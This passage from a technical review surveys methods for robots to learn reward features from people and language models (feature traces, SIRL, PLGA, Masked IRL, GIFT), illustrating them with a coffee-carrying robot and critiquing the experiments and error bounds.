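A second comparison, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, tested feature sets against a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations and raw measurements. The researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from the training data. According to the review, the error with learned features was about a third of the error with raw observations.

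That advantage depended on the quality of the features. Twelve novices taught features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a mouse. When the robot lacked only one of the features it needed, a feature taught by a novice still led to a better reward than learning from raw measurements. When the robot built its whole reward from the novices' features, it no longer had a reliable advantage. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because the pandemic had forced the study online and the competing network learned from an expert's demonstrations on a real arm. Still, the result shows that noise in a learned abstraction can cancel its benefit.

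*SIRL* comes closest to measuring the error term in the alignment formula. It froze each embedding and tested how well a linear map could recover four true features from it: height above the table, how upright the hand was, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person. With enough simulated similarity judgments, *SIRL*'s embeddings did better on this test than those from a network trained to reconstruct its input or from networks trained on people's preferences. A bad abstraction can also be worse than none. The networks trained on preferences often did worse than an untrained network with random weights, probably because they had learned spurious correlations.

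With real people, the learned rewards improved much less than in simulation. Ten participants gave 100 judgments each about trajectories that differed in two features. The resulting embedding recovered those features about twice as well as a random one, and it also helped the robot learn the preferences of people whose judgments it had not used. Some participants had trouble deciding which trajectories were most similar when both features changed, which suggests that their answers partly reflected how much they cared about each feature.

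In both *SIRL* and the experiments on feature sets, the true features were formulas the researchers wrote. The results therefore measure how well a robot can recover a known description, but not how close it came to what participants had in mind. Bobu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that by explaining to participants what might matter, they had "almost 'engineered'" the descriptions they were trying to learn.

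The tests also covered only some of the ways conditions can change. The robots had to cope with new arm positions, new combinations of preferences and, in one experiment with feature sets, a laptop in a different place. None had to recognize that an old concern applied to a new kind of object. The laptop feature on the real arm measured the horizontal distance from the hand to the laptop's known position, so even a robot that had learned it accurately would still carry coffee over a tablet.

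## Abstractions taught by people

An owner who sees the coffee robot heading for her tablet can push its arm away. For the push to have a lasting effect, the robot has to recognize that it lacks a feature, learn that feature from her and reuse it in later tasks. Between 2018 and 2025, Andreea Bobu and various coauthors developed methods for each of these steps.

### Detecting that a feature is missing

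A robot that learns from pushes usually treats every push as evidence about the features it already has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push happens to bring its arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

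Their remedy assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down, so a sideways push that lowers it slightly was probably about something else. The robot compares the person's push u with u\*, the weakest push that would have changed its features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of independent directions a push can have, and ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push. The result, β̂, estimates β in the Boltzmann model. A low value can mean that the robot's features don't account for the push, even if the person was careful.

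Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and a push has a sideways and a downward component. A push of 4 units sideways and 1 unit down has a squared strength of 17. A push of 1 unit straight down, with a squared strength of 1, would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × (17 − 1)), or about 0.06. A push of 0.5 units sideways and 4 units down has a squared strength of 16.25, compared with 16 for the equivalent push straight down, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × (16.25 − 16)), or 4.

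To find out which values of β̂ indicate a missing feature, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a real seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. They told each person what to correct, such as the cup's angle, and calculated β̂ with and without that feature in the robot's list. β̂ was close to zero when the feature was missing, and varied widely but was higher on average when it was included. They fitted curves to these values so the robot could convert any new β̂ into a probability p that the push concerned a feature it had. Each feature needed its own curves, so designers who add a feature must also collect more pushes whose purpose they know.

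The robot then learns less from pushes it cannot explain. Roughly, its update becomes

new w = old w + α p (φ(corrected) − φ(planned))

In the full rule, the factor p also depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve for them numerically. In the earlier example, a robot whose only feature was route length learned to prefer longer routes after six pushes away from a laptop. If p were 0.05, the same six pushes would move the weight on length only from −1 to −0.94. The robot would still correctly take short routes across an empty table, but it would also still carry coffee over the laptop.

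Twelve participants then corrected the arm in four tasks. It carried a cup too high in two tasks and held the cup at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Estimating its confidence led to significantly lower regret than trusting every push equally when the robot lacked the feature, but made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated its confidence. The researchers had shown them the path to aim for, so the study tested how well the robot handled pushes it could not explain, not whether it could learn what each person privately wanted.

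In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification*, their 2020 extension of this work, Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the push and continue. Ignoring the push would be a poor choice for a robot carrying hot coffee, because the push may be its only sign of danger.

### Missed gaps and false alarms

The 2020 work also applied the method to demonstrations. The robot calculated the probability of each combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the robot's arm, which held a cup, from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. They first tried to avoid the laptop. The robot had a feature for this task, and ten of the 12 demonstrations gave it high confidence in the right weights. It had no feature for keeping the cup away from people's bodies, and when they tried to do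 that, its confidence was low for every set of weights.

This result did not hold from a different starting position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. When it used all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence fell, but it still slightly favored the laptop explanation. A robot can therefore fail to detect that it lacks a feature when that feature happens to correlate with one it has.

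The robot can also infer that it lacks a feature when it doesn't. In one task, the researchers asked people to keep a cup close to the table, which the robot's feature measured by adding up the cup's height over the whole path. The best path by that measure lowers the cup immediately and then moves it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot could not clearly identify the right weights from a single demonstration, although it did from all 12. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. An owner who habitually pushes the arm at an odd angle might therefore cause the robot to infer that it lacks a feature it already has.

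A faulty sensor could cause the same false alarm. Bobu and colleagues assumed that the robot knew where everything was. If its camera placed the laptop 20 cm to the left of its true position, a push directly away from the real laptop could look like an inefficient way to avoid the position the camera reported. The robot might then ask the owner to teach it about laptops again, although more teaching would not correct the camera's error.

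### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have the robot ask for lessons when its confidence falls below a threshold. Each lesson is a feature trace, a recorded movement from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, a person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from several heights and in several directions. She doesn't have to demonstrate the whole task or decide how much the laptop matters compared with a short route.

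A single trace yields many comparisons, because the feature should be stronger at every earlier position than at every later one. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 positions, which form 741 ordered pairs. The method also assumes that the feature is equally strong at the start of every trace and equally weak at the end. Ten traces of 39 positions therefore provide 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties.

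The researchers used these comparisons to train a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. It takes the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects or, for a feature such as keeping a cup upright, the orientation of the robot's hand, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which tolerates some wrong comparisons, so a brief wobble back towards the laptop doesn't ruin a trace. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0, then uses the push it could not explain to set the weight.

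An expert compared feature traces with full demonstrations on a real arm in three tasks. In each task, the robot lacked one relevant feature: distance from a laptop, height above the table, or distance from a person. Traces led to a more accurate reward in all three, even though the demonstrations were longer, with 61 positions on average. Extra demonstrations did not consistently help. The robot also planned better paths with the rewards learned from traces, on 100 random pairs of starting points and goals.

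Twelve novices later taught a simulated arm, giving ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's, and the researchers found no significant difference between the novices and the expert. This is weak evidence that novices teach as well as experts, because there were only 12 of them and all had technical backgrounds. The participants who taught best were also more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results, which suggests that people can partly tell whether a lesson has worked.

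Feature traces can also contain spurious correlations. If the hand turns as it moves away from the laptop, the network may learn to measure the turn. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so they gave the network one or the other. Somebody therefore had to know which kind of measurement the new feature depended on. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to find traces cumbersome for features that change abruptly, such as a strict limit.

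*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues' 2022 extension of this work, also lets people teach every feature in advance, one at a time, and then demonstrate how to combine them. Teaching can then begin before anything goes wrong, but the owner has to think of the features herself.

### Asking which movements are alike

People cannot always name what they care about, or separate it into features they could teach one by one. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues instead showed people three trajectories at a time and asked which two were most similar. A person may judge two routes similar, even if they look quite different, because both stay close to the table and far from the laptop.

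A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. Suppose the person picks A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C. The training penalty for that answer is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + m, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a margin. The penalty is zero when A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by at least the margin. For example, let the margin be 1, and suppose the network describes each trajectory by a single number: 0 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. The squared distances are 4 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 9 between B and C, so the penalty is 4. If training moves B to 1 and C to −2, the penalty falls to zero.

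Bobu and colleagues tested the resulting descriptions by using each one to learn 20 new preferences. On a simulated arm, where each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, 1,000 similarity answers led to more accurate rewards than 1,000 preference answers. The preference answers came from one, 10 or 50 simulated people, and designers would have had to choose that number well. With 50 people, each gave only 20 answers, which was too few to teach the network much.

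The study with ten real participants compared *SIRL* only with an untrained network with random weights, which had been the best realistic baseline in simulation. The study therefore doesn't show that similarity questions work better with real people than the other ways of training a network.

Participants had trouble when both features changed, and some judged the same trajectories differently from different camera angles. The network may also have blended the two features. The method cannot detect that a feature is missing. For example, if none of the trajectories passes near a cat, the answers contain no information about cats.

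### Finding out what does not matter

A robot can also fail because it responds to something irrelevant. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, give the example of a robot that learned in a factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs, and then crashes when its new owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees the crash but may blame the coffee table. Their method searches for the cause and then asks her whether it should matter:

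1. The owner reports the failure and demonstrates the right behaviour once.
2. The system edits the robot's view of the scene, for example by changing an object's material or removing the object, and runs the policy on the edited scene. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the owner did.
3. The owner compares the failed run with the successful one and says whether the edited property matters for the task.
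4. If it doesn't, the system copies her demonstration with every possible value of that property and trains the policy on the copies.

The successful run is a counterfactual demonstration, because it shows what the robot would have done in a slightly different scene. If the robot succeeds when the mug is ceramic instead of glass, the mug's material probably caused the crash. But the system cannot determine whether the material should affect the robot's behavior, because another owner might not count a glass object as a mug.

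Peng and colleagues tested the method with real users in three simulated environments: a simple navigation task, a maze with a key and a locked door, and VIMA, which has objects in 29 shapes and 81 colours. They report that counterfactual demonstrations helped users identify irrelevant properties more accurately, and that the policies then needed fewer new demonstrations. If an object's colour doesn't matter, for example, one demonstration in VIMA can become 81, one for each colour.

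The search covers only the properties that the designers list, and they must also supply software that can edit each one. If a reflection caused the crash and reflections are not on the list, the search will miss it. The method can also fail when the teacher behaves unusually. If the owner fetches the mug by a route the robot would never take, no edit will make the robot's actions match hers, even when the material was the cause.

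A wrong answer from the owner could be worse than no answer, because it trains the robot to ignore something it may later need to consider. For example, while watching the robot fetch empty mugs, she might say that it doesn't matter how full a mug is. The robot could then ignore the risk of a spill when it carries a full mug past her laptop.

### Adapting a feature to its context

Calibrated features are meant for properties like the fullness of a mug, which matter only in combination with something else. To learn them, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ask people about one feature at a time. For example, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better keeps a suitable distance from a laptop. An empty mug near the laptop is better in this respect than a full mug in the same place. The person can also answer that the two situations are equal, for example if the feature is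 distance from a stove and the stove is off in both. These ties teach the robot which differences to ignore, and the training gives them ten times the weight of other answers.

Each feature has its own small network, with three layers of 32 units. The network takes in the basic feature and the robot's whole state (23 numbers in the experiments) and outputs the calibrated feature. It must learn from the answers which of these numbers are relevant, for example that the laptop feature depends on how full the cup is and not on the heat of the stove. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features. Because the networks are separate, the robot can add a feature without retraining the others. The basic feature could also come from feature traces.

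The researchers first tested the method with simulated users. A simulated arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil near a stove. The block's weight, the cup's fullness, the utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat varied. The baselines were networks that learned one shared description from answers to preference questions about 1, 10, 25 or 50 tasks. After this initial training, every method learned 10 new rewards.

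When context affected only one feature, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate than the best baseline after 5 to 10 preference answers per reward. This advantage came partly from assuming that the user could identify the affected feature, which let the method ask all 100 of its initial questions about it. When context affected all three features, the method asked 100 questions about each and still did better than the baselines, but by less.

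The 12 participants in the user study taught two features, with 100 answers each. They then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature: the basic one, and calibrated ones trained on their first 25, first 50 or all 100 answers. They rated every calibrated version above the basic one, and the 50-answer version above the 25-answer one, but the ratings levelled off after that. They judged the versions on a screen, where they could inspect how each feature changed with context. Their ratings are good evidence that people can teach a relationship and recognize it afterwards. Testing whether the robot then behaves as they want would require having it carry utensils around a kitchen.

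In the simulations, some calibrated features failed in the cases they were meant for. The laptop feature still mattered somewhat when the cup was empty, as did the stove feature when the stove was off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing the questions at random, which can leave important situations uncovered, and suggest having the robot choose more informative questions. The problem did not appear in the user study, where heat and sharpness had only a few possible values.

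The robot must also be able to measure the context. If it cannot tell its owner's favorite mug from the others, it cannot learn to carry that mug closer to the table, no matter how many questions the owner answers.

### How much people have to do

| Method | Human input in the tests | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence estimates | Pushes during the task | Someone notices a problem and pushes the arm |
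| Feature traces | 10 recordings per feature from each novice | The robot cannot explain a push, or someone thinks of the feature |
| Similarity questions | 1,000 answers, 100 from each of ten people | Nothing |
| Counterfactual demonstrations | One demonstration per failure, and an answer about its cause | The robot fails and someone reports it |
| Calibrated features | 100 answers per feature, with little benefit after 50 | Someone recognizes that context affects the feature |

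Participants in the study of calibrated features answered 250 questions, including practice, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. That is at most about 22 seconds per question, including time for instructions and ratings. At that pace, one person would need about six hours to give 1,000 similarity answers, which few owners would do for a new appliance. Similarity answers would probably take even longer, because each requires comparing three moving trajectories instead of two still scenes.

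Because *SIRL*'s description also worked for new people, a manufacturer could collect similarity answers from people other than the owner before selling the robot. This would suit calibrated features less well, because people differ on how context should matter. A manufacturer could supply a common starting point, and each owner could then spend perhaps 20 minutes answering 50 questions about a feature she wants to change.

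Questions asked before deployment can also reveal a concern before anything goes wrong, but only if they describe situations that involve that concern. Someone still has to notice any problem the questions don't cover.

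## Abstractions built with language models

A language model can supply some concerns that the robot has not been taught. Its training text contains a great deal about coffee, electronics and the damage that spills cause, so it can often infer that a tablet needs the same care as a laptop. Since 2024, researchers have used this general knowledge to identify which parts of a scene matter for a task. Unlike the pretrained reward models described earlier, which score a robot's behaviour themselves, the language model here only selects what a separately trained policy or reward should take into account.

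### Filtering a scene with an instruction

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, introduced language-guided abstraction (LGA), which uses an instruction to filter the robot's camera image:

1. Software turns the image into a list of objects, with their colours and positions.
2. A language model picks the items on the list that matter for the instruction.
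3. The system turns the shortened list back into an image, in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all other pixels are 0.

The robot then learns from demonstrations by behavioural cloning, using the filtered image. Its policy never receives the instruction. A robot that has learned to fetch tomatoes and apples can respond to "Bring me a fruit" because the filtered image shows a fruit in the same way as before.

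The researchers tested LGA with GPT-4 in VIMA, the simulator with 29 shapes and 81 colours and textures. For each instruction, GPT-4 received one yes-or-no question about each shape and each colour or texture, 110 in total. Asking about every combination would have taken 2,349 questions. However, because the filter treats shape and colour separately, it cannot represent a requirement that depends on the combination. If "something ripe" includes red tomatoes and green limes, the filter will also let through green tomatoes.

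The main experiment had 13 scenarios, such as "Bring me something to drink water out of" and "Sweep the block without touching the pan". Policies trained on LGA's filtered images succeeded more often than ordinary imitation at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50. They did about as well as policies for which people had chosen the relevant features by hand. The 18 people who chose the features needed significantly less time when they started from GPT-4's answers. LGA also performed better with new colours and extra objects.

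Even in a small artificial world, both GPT-4 and the researchers made mistakes in their lists. For "a vowel that has multiple colors on it", GPT-4 wrongly accepted plain yellow and dark green. The list of consonants in the researchers' answer key left out the letter T, which GPT-4 had included.

Peng and colleagues also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Spot learned two tasks, fetching fruit and throwing away drinks, from one demonstration of each. It completed both consistently with new objects. Most failures happened because the software detected an object but could not describe it properly.

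The filter could remove the laptop from the coffee robot's image. "Bring me the coffee" doesn't mention a laptop, so the language model might keep only the mug and the owner. If it did, even a hundred demonstrations of the detour could not teach the robot what the detour was for. LGA can also give the policy the original image alongside the filtered one, which keeps the laptop visible but brings back the irrelevant details that the filter was meant to remove.

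### Inferring a preference from a change in behaviour

In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy for incomplete instructions. Suppose the owner carries coffee straight over an apple but detours around a laptop. The instruction is the same both times, so something she didn't mention must explain the difference.

The preference-conditioned method, PLGA, searches for pairs of demonstrations whose movements differ by more than a set amount even though LGA filters both starting scenes to the same image. GPT-4 then receives descriptions of the two scenes and generates preferences that could explain the difference, with a probability for each. The system adds the most likely preference to the instruction and filters the scene again. With "avoid electronics" added, for example, the filtered image includes the laptop that was previously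 removed.

If GPT-4's probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot asks the user instead. It measures the spread by entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The researchers set the threshold at 1.0. Three explanations with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% have an entropy of 0.61, so the robot would accept the first. Three equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1.10, so it would ask. However, an even split between two explanations has an entropy of only 0.69, so the robot would pick one without asking. With logarithms to base 2, an even split would have an entropy of exactly 1, and the robot would ask.

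The simulated tests in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* covered nine scenarios with an unstated preference, such as keeping away from hot or sharp objects. Each scenario had 20 demonstrations, half with the relevant property and half without. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and ordinary imitation, but the difference was statistically significant in only four scenarios. Each evaluation used just five test scenes, which may explain some of the uncertainty.

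Twelve people then tried stating their preferences in words and editing a list of relevant features, and found stating preferences much less frustrating and effortful. Policies that used their answers also outperformed those from methods that did not collect any. These preferences, such as a favorite food, could not be inferred from general knowledge, and GPT-4's probabilities were more evenly spread for them than for the generic ones.

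The test most relevant to the coffee robot used Spot. In the demonstrations, a person guided the robot straight past a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The robot later went around a laptop, although no demonstration had included one, and walked across a pair of pants.

This result doesn't show what the robot had learned to avoid. It would detour around both the drill and the laptop if it were avoiding electronics, hard objects, or anything that might trip it. A test with a wooden box on the floor would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

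### Proposing missing features

LGA and PLGA filter the scene for imitation and do not produce a reward. An adaptive version of language-guided abstraction, also from 2024, learns a reward by alternating between two steps. A language model proposes a feature that people would understand and that could help explain the demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning then assigns weights to the features. If the reward still lacks a feature it needs, the method can detect this and define another without human input. In simulation and on real robots, it learned rewards from a few demonstrations that also worked in new situations.

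If the coffee robot's only feature is route length and the owner demonstrates a detour, the robot could infer that she likes long routes, as it did in the earlier example. A language model that compares the detour with the shortest path might instead propose distance from the laptop as a feature. With this feature, the robot could explain the detour and still take short routes across an empty table. The owner would not have to record ten feature traces, but she would have to demonstrate the detour at least once, and the language model would have to guess her reason correctly.

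### Treating the model's answers as hints

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the language model misjudges which details of a scene are relevant. In the study, a robot arm hands a coffee mug to a person across a table with a laptop on it. Nineteen numbers describe the scene: the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the positions of the person and laptop, and the height of the table. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

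The obvious way to use these marks is to set every irrelevant number to zero. Masked IRL instead adds a penalty while the robot learns its reward:

λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward changes by 0.3 when the robot adds noise to an irrelevant number, that number adds 0.3λ to the penalty, while a relevant number adds nothing. The penalty tends to make the reward depend less on numbers marked irrelevant, but strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh it.

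This flexibility helped when the marks were imperfect. With perfect marks, both approaches outperformed a baseline that used the instruction only as an extra input to the reward. With GPT-4o's marks, setting numbers to zero worked poorly, especially when there were many demonstrations, because more data could not restore the discarded information. Masked IRL still outperformed the baseline, which needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it.

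The simulated users had 242 possible preferences, since each of five features could attract, repel or not matter, and at least one had to matter. On a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. When the robot chose among recorded trajectories, Masked IRL using GPT-4o's marks had 45% less regret than the baseline, and with perfect marks it had 59% less.

Hwang and colleagues also tested vague instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table". GPT-5 compared each demonstration with the shortest path between the same points and suggested what the person might have meant. The correct meaning was among its suggestions 76.4% of the time. GPT-4o then marked the relevant numbers.

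| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers marked relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers, but it didn't reduce the share of relevant ones that GPT-4o missed. Those omissions endanger a laptop more than the irrelevant numbers do. The effect on the final rewards may also look better than usual, because Hwang and colleagues trained on the clarifications from the most accurate of five rounds. And since the 19 numbers describe no objects besides the table and the laptop, no answer from a language model could make this robot avoid another object, such as a cat.

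### GIFT: matching new objects to old ones

*GIFT* (Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards; Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) deals with objects that were absent from training. A robot that learns from detours around a laptop may acquire a reward for avoiding laptops, although its owner wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. GIFT keeps that reward and changes the robot's description of the new scene so that the reward applies.

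In the paper's main example, a person teaches a robot to pack a bag for an art class by packing a paintbrush. Later, the robot finds molding clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. A system that compares pictures may choose the scrubber because it looks like a paintbrush, and one that compares words may choose the toothbrush. But if the intent is to pack art supplies, the clay is the best match. If the intent is instead to set aside painting supplies, watercolors and an easel match, but the clay does not.

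GIFT works as follows:

1. The robot learns a reward from the person's demonstrations, using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.
2. GPT-4o compares those demonstrations with reference trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest paths. It receives them as lists of measurements, such as the distance between two objects at each moment, with a description of each measurement. The prompt asks for three possible motives, the likeliest first, in terms of categories instead of particular objects.
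3. A second prompt turns the motives into questions that group the training objects, such as "is this a fruit?"
4. In a new scene, GPT-4o matches each object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor. The robot then scores its possible trajectories as if the training objects were there.

If f is the matching and R the learned reward, the score of a new trajectory ξ′ is

R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

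In the earlier example, the direct path has length 2, the detour has length 3, and passing over a laptop carries a 5-point penalty. Now the robot encounters objects that are new to it.

| Object on the direct path | GPT-4o's match | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Laptop | −7 | −3 |
| Apple | Distractor | −2 | −3 |
| Tablet | Distractor (a mistake) | −2 | −3 |

When the matches are right, the robot goes around the tablet and straight over the apple without any new training. The last row shows how much this behavior depends on the matches.

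### What the GIFT experiments found

Amin and colleagues used four tasks with a simulated arm: keeping liquids away from water-sensitive objects, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing either art supplies or reading material into a backpack, and putting either valuables or electronics in a drawer. The paper's summary mentions over 50 unseen objects, but in its description of the tasks that figure includes the training objects.

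The researchers compared GIFT with matching by pictures, matching by words, and GPT-4o without an inferred intent. Each method scored pairs of new trajectories, and the researchers counted how often it favored the one the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks, and by 7% in the other two, which include the task most like the coffee scene. One possible reason for the smaller lead in that task is that keeping liquids away from electronics is general knowledge, whereas nobody can tell from the objects alone whether a person is packing for an art class or a train journey.

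The picture and word methods are fairly weak baselines because they used two older networks, DINO and BERT, and the pictures were generated images of each kind of object instead of photographs of the scene. The comparison with GPT-4o alone is more informative because it isolates the contribution of the demonstrations. Without an inferred intent, GPT-4o often labeled relevant objects as distractors because it had no information about which ones the person cared about.

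Amin and colleagues also chose objects to mislead each method. A toothbrush has a similar name to a paintbrush, a broomstick looks like a paintbrush, and a paper ring resembles a diamond ring. Other objects could be grouped by material or by use: a metal paintbrush and a screwdriver are both metal, but the paintbrush belongs with a wooden pencil if the person wants art supplies. GIFT made few errors of either kind on these objects. The picture and word methods made many, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose their best similarity thresholds.

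To check the first stage, the researchers measured how similar GPT-4o's descriptions of the intent were to the true ones. They were more similar than a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects", but that is a weak baseline. Two sentences can also be very similar by this kind of measure and still differ on whether a handwritten notebook counts.

The tests on a real Franka arm covered packing art supplies and storing valuables. GPT-4o inferred the intent from demonstrations on the arm. The researchers then gave each method sets of four feasible trajectories, each moving a different unseen object. GIFT favored molding clay for the art supplies task and an iPhone for the valuables task, and treated the misleading objects as distractors. This is good evidence that the inference can work with real demonstrations. But the tests only required choosing the right object from a small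 set, and neither task involved avoiding damage to something in the arm's way.

### What the error bound covers

Matching could in principle distort the reward badly, so Amin and colleagues derive a limit on the distortion. Let K be a similarity between two states, from 0 to 1, judged by the inferred intent ω̂. They assume that the reward is smooth, or Lipschitz, with respect to this similarity. For some constant L, the rewards of any two states differ by at most L(1 − K). Adding this up over a trajectory gives

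|R̃(ξ′) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L Σ (1 − K(f(s′ₜ), s′ₜ | ω̂))

where s′ₜ is the new state at step t. If L is 10 and every matched state has a similarity of 0.9, for example, each step can change the score by at most 1 point.

The bound does not account for errors in the inferred intent, because K measures similarity by that same intent. Suppose the owner wants to keep coffee away from anything that water would ruin, but GPT-4o infers that she is worried about electronics. By that standard, her handwritten notes are just like an apple, so K is 1 and the bound on the error is 0. The robot scores the path over her notes at −2, but she would score it at −7. The bound misses this difference because the formula does not include her score.

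The bound's smoothness assumption also fails in the case where GIFT is useful. R(ξ′) is the score that the learned reward would give the new trajectory without any matching. In the coffee example, a reward that depends only on laptops gives the path over a tablet −2, and GIFT correctly changes this to −7. If K is 1 for the tablet and the laptop, the score cannot change under the bound. The bound would make more sense if R(ξ′) were the owner's own score, but the assumption would then be that she treats objects as alike whenever they are alike under the inferred intent, which is in doubt.

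Amin and colleagues call the assumption mild and suggest satisfying it with a graded measure of similarity. They acknowledge that the bound provides only "some intuition" for their own version, in which K is either 0 or 1.

### Two intents that fit the same demonstrations

A demonstrated detour around a laptop fits "keep liquids away from electronics" and "keep liquids away from anything that water would ruin" equally well. More demonstrations of the same detour wouldn't separate the two, so the choice between them depends entirely on the language model's general knowledge. Amin and colleagues list unpredictable changes in the breadth of the model's stated intents as a limitation.

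The difference matters as soon as the owner leaves her notes on the table. One demonstration with notes and no laptop would distinguish the intents, but the robot has to detect that it needs one. GIFT's first prompt produces three motives, which might include both intents. The later steps reduce them to a single match for each object, and the robot has no way to ask which motive is right.

In the experiments, GPT-4o repeated the matching ten times and the system kept the most common answer. This reduces random errors, but it also discards any disagreement between runs, which is a useful sign of uncertainty. If four runs matched the notes to the laptop and six labeled them a distractor, the final answer would be the same as if all ten had labeled them a distractor.

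### A relevant object labeled a distractor

The robot loses 1 point for mistakenly matching an apple to the laptop, but 4 points for mistakenly labeling a tablet a distractor.

Let p be the probability that an unfamiliar object needs the same care as a laptop. The direct path averages −2 − 5p and the detour −3, so the detour is better when p is above 20%. If three runs in ten match the object to the laptop, p is roughly 30%, the direct path averages −3.5, and the robot should take the detour. But majority voting labels the object a distractor and sends the robot straight over it.

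GIFT's prompt has a similar bias because it tells GPT-4o to label an object a distractor if it cannot find a strong match. This is sensible for packing a bag, where the robot can leave an object on the table if the model is unsure about it. But a robot carrying coffee would not protect the objects the model is unsure about. Amin and colleagues note that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain. They propose asking the user further questions as future work, which PLGA already did in a simple form in 2024.

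Errors can also occur before the language model is used. GIFT's experiments assumed that the robot had a correct written description of every object. A real robot has to get those descriptions from its cameras, and poor descriptions caused most of Spot's failures with both LGA and PLGA. If the software describes a tablet in a leather case as a notebook, GPT-4o's reasoning may be correct for a notebook but wrong for the tablet. An object's name can also omit a relevant detail, such as whether a mug has a lid.

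### A user with unusual preferences

Suppose the owner takes the detour to keep the robot's arm from blocking her light from the window, and isn't worried about the laptop. A language model that compares her demonstration with the shortest path will probably infer that she fears spills, because that is the usual reason for keeping coffee away from a laptop. The robot would then avoid a tablet even in a dark corner, and would block her light when the table is empty.

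Asking the user when GPT-4 is uncertain wouldn't help much with the detour. PLGA asks about favorite foods because GPT-4 spreads its probability over many foods. For the detour, GPT-4 might put most of its probability on one ordinary but wrong explanation, so PLGA wouldn't ask. The risk of this error is highest when an unusual user's behaviour looks the same as everyone else's.

GIFT's fixed reward limits the damage from a wrongly inferred motive in one case. An owner who doesn't mind coffee above her laptop will demonstrate the direct path, which is the same as the reference path. GPT-4o must still name three motives, so it may attribute to her a concern she doesn't have. But if the robot has learned a laptop weight of 0 from her demonstrations, matching a tablet to the laptop adds no penalty, and the robot takes the direct path, as she wants.

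### Borrowed common sense as a specification

A designer who lists a robot's features has at least decided what to include. If a language model makes the list instead, its general knowledge becomes part of the robot's specification, perhaps without anyone having examined it. When the model leaves out the owner's notes, the robot ignores them just as it would if a designer had forgotten them. Peng, Bobu and their coauthors acknowledge that internet text is biased and doesn't represent people's preferences around the world. Households whose habits are rare in that text are more likely to get the wrong defaults.

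Replacing the language model could also change the specification, even if nobody edits the reward. A newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might well make better matches, but it could also change how thousands of robots treat objects, including objects that nobody checked after the update.

Defenders can reply that this specification is unusually easy to examine. LGA produces a list, PLGA a stated preference, and GIFT a sentence about intent and a set of matches. An owner who reads "keep liquids away from electronics" can add her notes to the rule in a few seconds, but she could not make the same change to the numbers inside an embedding. *GRACE* (2025) applies the same idea to the whole reward. It uses a language model to search for reward code that explains a set of demonstrations in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with written goals. Some of these rewards gave too little guidance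 for an agent to learn the right behaviour, so a later stage adds rewards for intermediate progress.

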